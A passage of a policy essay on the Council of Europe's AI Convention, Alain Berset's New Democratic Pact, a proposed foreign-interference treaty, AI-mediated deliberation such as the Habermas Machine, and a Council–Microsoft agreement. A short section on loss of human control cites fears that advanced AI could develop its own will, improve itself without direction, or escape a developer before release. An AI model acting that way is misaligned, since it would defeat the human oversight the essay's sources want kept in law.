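The Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, is more direct in the Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026), published on 13 November, where he asks readers to imagine profiling software turning the choice of military targets into an automated "factory of targets". He wants states to guarantee in law that humans keep meaningful control over the use of force. According to Ancsy (2026), in *Európa Tanács*, he also warned that AI developed for war can move into civilian life, where it can manipulate information or disrupt infrastructure. If he is right, a treaty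 that covers only civilian uses will often come after the technology has spread.

The third gap is in the treaty's coverage of private companies. The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must address the risks, but it can choose between applying the treaty's duties to them directly and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty therefore fully covers a company that searches for faces on behalf of the police, while a supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters may be subject only to the other measures its government chooses. Tech Policy Press' *Time for an international treaty on artificial intelligence* argues that the problems are clearest in the private sector, and gives surveillance in workplaces and classrooms as an example.

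Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law who took part in the drafting for civil society, told Reuters in September 2024 that the treatment of companies was a double standard and that the duties came with so many caveats that it was doubtful anyone could enforce them. The enforcement provisions support her doubt. States report on their progress to a Conference of the Parties, where the member governments meet, and settle disputes by negotiation. Nobody can bring a case in Strasbourg for a breach of the AI Convention alone. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, is more hopeful about the follow-up, which could give outside groups a larger role, and expects much to depend on the EU.

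The EU plans to carry out the treaty through its AI Act, so the Digital Omnibus also matters for the treaty. If the EU postpones the Act's rules on high-risk systems, it also postpones much of the treaty's practical effect in the EU, the party that both critics and supporters are counting on.

### The case for flexibility

Berset calls the treaty "binding, but flexible", and its negotiators regard the flexibility as its purpose. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, who led the talks, stresses that 55 countries took part and that the treaty is a framework of principles for any country that values human rights, not only European ones (Schneider, in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Those countries have different legal systems, and some would have refused to let an international treaty govern their companies or intelligence services. *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026), from the Berlin policy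 institute GPPi, supports the wider point that AI crosses borders and develops faster than national governments can regulate it.

A common minimum is a reasonable answer to the race to the bottom. Countries undercut one another because each fears acting alone, and a shared minimum removes some of that fear. But it only works if it is high enough to matter and the countries most likely to undercut others accept it. The negotiators accepted a lower minimum to get more countries to join, so it is fair to judge them by how many have joined.

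The treaty has drawn a respectable number of signatures, but ratification has been very slow. Canada and Japan joined eleven earlier signatories in February 2025, and the Council of Europe's latest available count, issued after Berset's July essay, lists 21, including all members of the G7 group of large advanced economies. The same count includes only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty takes effect just over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three are by Council of Europe member states. On those figures, it is not in force and is four ratifications short, and the EU's doesn't count towards the required three because the EU isn't a member state.

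Even Switzerland, whose ambassador led the talks, is moving slowly toward ratification. Its government confirmed in February 2025 that it intended to ratify, but it expected to begin consulting the public on the necessary changes to Swiss law only by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Council of Europe had begun studying a possible AI treaty in 2019.

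Berset's favourite precedent is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. It opened for signature in 2001, took effect in 2004 and now has around 80 parties from every inhabited continent, so a slow start is little evidence that a treaty will fail. However, governments had a selfish reason to join that treaty, because it helps their police obtain evidence from abroad, whereas the AI Convention mostly limits what governments themselves can do.

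### Loss of human control

Some people fear that advanced AI will escape human control, so that no law could restrain it. Berset doesn't raise this in his speeches at Davos, EuroDIG or New York, though he comes close. At Davos he borrowed Stephen Hawking's line that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The line comes from a 2016 speech in which Hawking also warned that AI might develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. Berset ended his New York speech by calling on people to "align technology with humanity". Researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, but Berset was calling for a "human-rights revolution". In TIME he insisted that law must cover "the evolutions of AI still to come", which could include a system that nobody controls, though his fear of "those who answer to no one"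 fits powerful people better.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

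The AI Convention would cover part of this problem, because its duties on reliability, oversight and risk management apply to powerful systems as well as simple ones. But it exempts research on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could lose control of a model before releasing it. That risk arguably brings testing such a model within the treaty, but only if someone recognises the danger in time.

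Burnham's compact would address the danger more directly but with less legal force. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill. Britain signed the AI Convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024 but, according to the Council of Europe, hasn't ratified it. The parties could one day add rules on human control, but the treaty first needs enough parties to take effect.

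## AI in the New Democratic Pact, as danger and as tool

The AI Convention mainly restrains the people who build and use AI systems. Berset wants the Pact to also teach people to question what AI shows them, protect public debate from foreign manipulation, and use AI to support democracy.

### What the Pact contains so far

Berset launched the Pact as a call to action in early 2025, and the member states endorsed it the same year. The first phase, a consultation, ends in December 2026. The Council of Europe expects final commitments in 2027 and will use the results to set its priorities for 2028 to 2031. Berset told an audience at the Finnish parliament in November 2025 that the Pact starts from the question of how democracy should adapt to new technologies and a new geopolitical situation (*The New Democratic Pact for Europe Kick-off Debate*). Its three pillars are learning and practising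 democracy, protecting it, and innovating for it.

The fullest guide to the Pact is the May 2026 report, whose six chapters each sort the organisation's existing work and possible directions into these pillars. Council of Europe staff warn that the chapters "do not constitute the content" of the future Pact and that new initiatives depend on decisions by member states. The report mentions a planned recommendation on deepfakes, for example, but governments have not yet agreed to make it part of the Pact.

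By May the consultation had received over 200 contributions from more than 100 contributors, in an organisation whose member states have nearly 700 million inhabitants. Many of the contributions came from the organisation's own networks and member states. Staff say the next phase should reach people who take little part in public life. They are right to try, because people who trust an institution enough to write to it can tell it little about how to win back those who don't.

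### AI in the three pillars

The main AI project in the learning pillar is AI literacy, which the report calls a "core democratic competence". People should understand how AI affects public debate and their own rights, as well as how to use it. Teachers already have a planning guide for lessons in digital citizenship, and a 2025 European year on the subject included activities in 19 member states. When the report came out, officials were still preparing a Committee of Ministers recommendation on AI literacy, a guide for schools called the Compass for AI and Education, and a road map for 2027 to 2031.

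Some experimental evidence supports this part of the programme, since even a brief lesson in how AI works gave people some protection against AI persuasion. But school lessons must still help pupils when they are old enough to vote, and by then the AI systems they studied will be long out of date. The report's emphasis on critical thinking is therefore more promising than teaching particular tools would be.

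The AI Convention and HUDERIA are the main legal safeguards in the protection pillar. The Committee of Ministers has also adopted recommendations on AI and equality and, in April 2026, on online safety. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announced a tool, funded by the organisation, to help detect algorithmic discrimination and find redress. Recommendations on deepfakes and on media pluralism online were still in preparation in May.

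A recommendation on deepfakes could help 46 countries agree on what to ban, what to label and how to leave room for satire, but recommendations are only advice to governments, so none of them would have to pass a law. Much of this pillar is similar advice, and its one binding treaty on AI isn't yet in force.

AI's benefits belong under the innovation pillar, but when Berset described that pillar in Berlin in July 2025, he said institutions must adapt to "hybrid threats like disinformation, AI, and cyberattacks". The Pact's web page on the pillar, the Council of Europe's *Innovating for Democracy*, is more positive. It promises to harness AI "for good", to involve citizens in decisions and to restore their trust in elections.

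The report's main plan here is an instrument on "public-interest innovation" in generative AI, which produces text, images and video. The organisation's Steering Committee on Democracy is developing it to give governments practical strategies for using such systems to become more transparent and accountable and to involve citizens. The projects already running are much more modest. One is the E-Democracy Lab, a multilingual catalogue of learning material on subjects such as elections and media literacy. Such a catalogue can be useful, but it doesn't show that AI can improve a democracy.

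### The proposed treaty on foreign interference

In *Opening Ceremony*, a speech to young people at a Strasbourg hackathon on 20 June 2025, Berset called for a Convention on Disinformation and Foreign Influence. It would distinguish between "opinion and deliberate disinformation", and between legitimate criticism and "strategic destabilisation". To support the proposal, he cited his first annual report, which found that disinformation had targeted elections in 41 of the 46 member states and that no strategy had stopped it from spreading.

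The first figure shows how common the problem is, but not how many votes changed. The second is an odd argument for a treaty, because if nothing has worked, writing the same measures into international law won't either. A treaty would need to contain something new.

Deliberate disinformation would also be hard to distinguish from sincere error. In the same speech, Berset returned to the German candidate's claim that Hitler was a communist. A court would have to decide that she didn't believe the claim before punishing it as deliberate disinformation. Few people would want judges ruling on what candidates believe during a campaign.

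By May 2026 the plan had changed. The report describes an instrument on foreign information manipulation and interference that "will not police speech but protect democratic choice". This shifts the focus from whether a message is true to how a foreign state behaves. Investigators would ask who controlled a network of accounts, who paid for it and whether those involved hid their role. In a case like Romania's, where 25,000 TikTok accounts suddenly became active, they could do that without ruling on whether any of the videos were true.

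The new name is also an improvement, because a European treaty against "foreign influence" would have given a respectable model to laws like the one Georgia passed in 2024. That law, on the "transparency of foreign influence", forces many organisations with foreign funding onto a special register, and critics see it as a weapon against independent groups. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Berset complains that civic space "shrinks under foreign influence laws".

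However, the narrower treaty would not cover AI videos like those attacking Péter Magyar in Hungary if a domestic party's supporters made them. That is the right choice for a treaty about interference, but it means Berset can't present the treaty as an answer to disinformation in general.

Foreign ministers settled the form of the instrument when they met in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, Berset later told the Parliamentary Assembly that they had agreed to work towards a framework convention.

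Governments that agree to work towards a treaty still have to negotiate, adopt, sign and ratify it. The AI Convention took about five years from the first studies to adoption. At that pace, the treaty Berset proposed in 2025 would be ready for signature around 2030, after most member states have held another national election. He told the hackathon that the window for action was "closing fast".

### The free-speech objection

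J.D. Vance, the American vice president, is the best-known critic of European policy on disinformation. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, he accused European governments of retreating from free speech and attacked the annulment of Romania's election. He argued that a democracy wasn't very strong to begin with if a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign advertising can destroy it.

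Berset quoted a version of this line at the hackathon and replied, "But we know better." He said that outrage gets clicks and clicks bring profit, so the most extreme voices rise. This answers part of the objection. If platforms promote inflammatory material for free, the size of the advertising budget is a poor measure of its reach. But it also weakens the case for his treaty, because a platform that rewards outrage will reward domestic outrage too, and rules about foreign states won't change how it ranks posts.

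The reply also doesn't address the fear of censorship. In Berlin, Berset called Vance's accusation unfair and said education was much of the answer. He also warned against double standards and against trading democratic security for "the illusion of control". Those are good principles, but a government that wants to silence its critics will also agree with them.

Targeting conduct rather than content is a better answer than any Berset gave in these speeches. A ban on secretly running thousands of fake accounts for a foreign state leaves everyone free to express the same opinions under their own names. It also fits Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to receive and share ideas "regardless of frontiers" and so entitles Europeans to read Russian opinions, however bad.

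Framework conventions often leave details to national law. If this one did, a government could call a newspaper's foreign grant "interference", or treat a protest movement as a foreign operation because foreign accounts had shared its posts. A treaty could address the objection by requiring proof of both deception and a link to a foreign state, and by letting an independent court review the evidence quickly. Without such limits, the promise not to police speech would depend on the goodwill of the government applying it.

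### What AI could do for democracy

In his New York speech, Berset said that "engines of division" can also drive progress. He named two uses, detecting lies and fighting crime, but gave no example of a system that does either.

The May 2026 report gives more examples, though some of the benefits, while valuable, aren't specific to democracies. AI has sped up scientific research, and the staff credit precision medicine and new drugs with saving countless lives. The organisation's own projects are more relevant to democracy. It is working on guidance for judges and prosecutors who use AI, and on digital tools to help states carry out the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. It also plans a dashboard to spot early signs of democratic decline in towns and regions, but the report doesn't explain how much of it would depend on AI.

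The Parliamentary Assembly has been more specific about what AI might do for citizens. According to the Council of Europe, the Assembly warned of AI's risks on 24 June 2026 but also said that AI could promote access to information and encourage deliberative democracy. Deliberative democracy means that citizens discuss a question at length and weigh reasons before anyone decides. A common form is the citizens' assembly, where organisers choose members by lottery to reflect the population.

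The Assembly's president, Theodoros Rousopoulos, had said at a conference in London the previous December that technology must serve representation and be "not its substitute". Under that rule, an AI system could summarise ten thousand responses to a public consultation, but elected politicians would still have to make the decision and answer for it.

### Testing AI as a mediator

There is decent evidence that AI can help people deliberate. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published a series of experiments in *Science* with 5,734 participants in Britain. They had built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions gain legitimacy from free and reasoned discussion.

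Members of small groups each wrote down their opinions on public policy questions. One AI model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then put forward the drafts with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it in response.

In one experiment, the researchers compared the machine with human mediators picked at random from the participants. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after AI mediation. The successful statements reflected minority objections as well as the majority view. The researchers then repeated the exercise as a virtual citizens' assembly, with a sample chosen to represent the British population, and found similar results.

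These gains are modest, and the human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that AI can replace a skilled facilitator. The machine also didn't check facts, and a group can agree on something false. The participants' conclusions had no practical consequences, and people may be less willing to accept a machine's compromise when their own taxes or housing are at stake. But skilled facilitators are scarce, and software could run hundreds of discussions at once.

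An AI mediator that writes the group's statement also has power over the group. The persuasion experiments showed how far an AI system can move opinion when its operator wants it to, and a slight bias in a summary would be harder to notice than an open argument. An authority using such a system would need to let outsiders test it and let participants reject its drafts.

Governments have tried simpler versions. In 2015 Taiwan used Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements, to look for common ground on how to regulate Uber. Ukraine is an obvious place for the Council of Europe to try something similar. Martial law has suspended elections there, and the Council's staff report that local citizens' assemblies help to keep democratic dialogue alive. Many Ukrainians are displaced or abroad and can't easily attend a meeting, so online mediation could be especially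 useful, if organisers could protect it from Russian interference.

Berset's case for AI as a tool is much less developed than his case for AI as a threat. He illustrates the dangers with specific countries, videos and elections, but mostly describes the benefits as things technology *can* do. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because a public authority has to design, buy and test a system before citizens can use it, while a forger needs nobody's permission. But he could have cited the Habermas Machine results, which were almost a year old when he spoke in New York, or Taiwan's experience, which was a decade old.

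### The agreement with Microsoft

The Council of Europe (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement with Microsoft in early October 2026 that sets up "a framework for cooperation" to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Daws (2026) reports in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* that they signed it in Strasbourg. The stated purpose is broad enough to cover anything from training judges to advising on standards, which raise very different concerns about the Council of Europe's independence.

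The Council of Europe has good reasons to cooperate with Microsoft. It doesn't build AI models, and its recommendations can't make them work in Europe's smaller languages. In a speech on digital inclusion, recorded in the Council of Europe's *Open Innovation Dialogue Hub launch event*, Berset praised the Council's partnership with the Microsoft Open Innovation Center and said that all of Europe's living languages need a strong place in the digital future. Speakers of Basque or Sorbian would benefit if AI systems worked well in their languages, and Microsoft can do far more than the Council to make that happen.

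The Council of Europe has also cooperated with technology companies since at least November 2017, when it exchanged letters with eight firms and six industry associations, according to its *Assessing challenges*. Partner companies have since joined expert meetings and working groups that help prepare its standards, the Council of Europe reports. They and civil society observers also gave "strong input" while states negotiated the AI Convention, according to the Council of Europe (2025).

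That treaty ended up less strict with private companies than with public authorities. Several governments, above all the United States, reportedly wanted this too, so the companies may not have caused it. But a critic could reasonably ask how much the companies' access contributed.

Microsoft's position is especially delicate because it sells software and AI services to governments. A ministry that follows HUDERIA may well be assessing a Microsoft product with a method written by an organisation that partners with Microsoft. The agreement is also in tension with the planned instrument on public-interest AI, which is meant to promote "digital autonomy" and avoid "reinforcing dependency or concentration of power".

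A week after the signing was reported, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI, and called for global rules led by Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*). Smith may well be sincere, but large companies can also comply with rules more easily than small competitors can, and they have strong views about what those rules should be.

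The Council of Europe could answer most of these doubts by publishing the full terms, any money or free services involved, and a record of Microsoft's part in drafting standards. It adopted a Transparency Framework in 2025 that promotes a public register of its documents. It could also invite company staff to give evidence but exclude them from meetings where officials decide the rules for companies. Berset asks platforms to be open about how they promote or silence content, and his request would be more convincing if his organisation were equally open about its dealings with the companies it wants to regulate.
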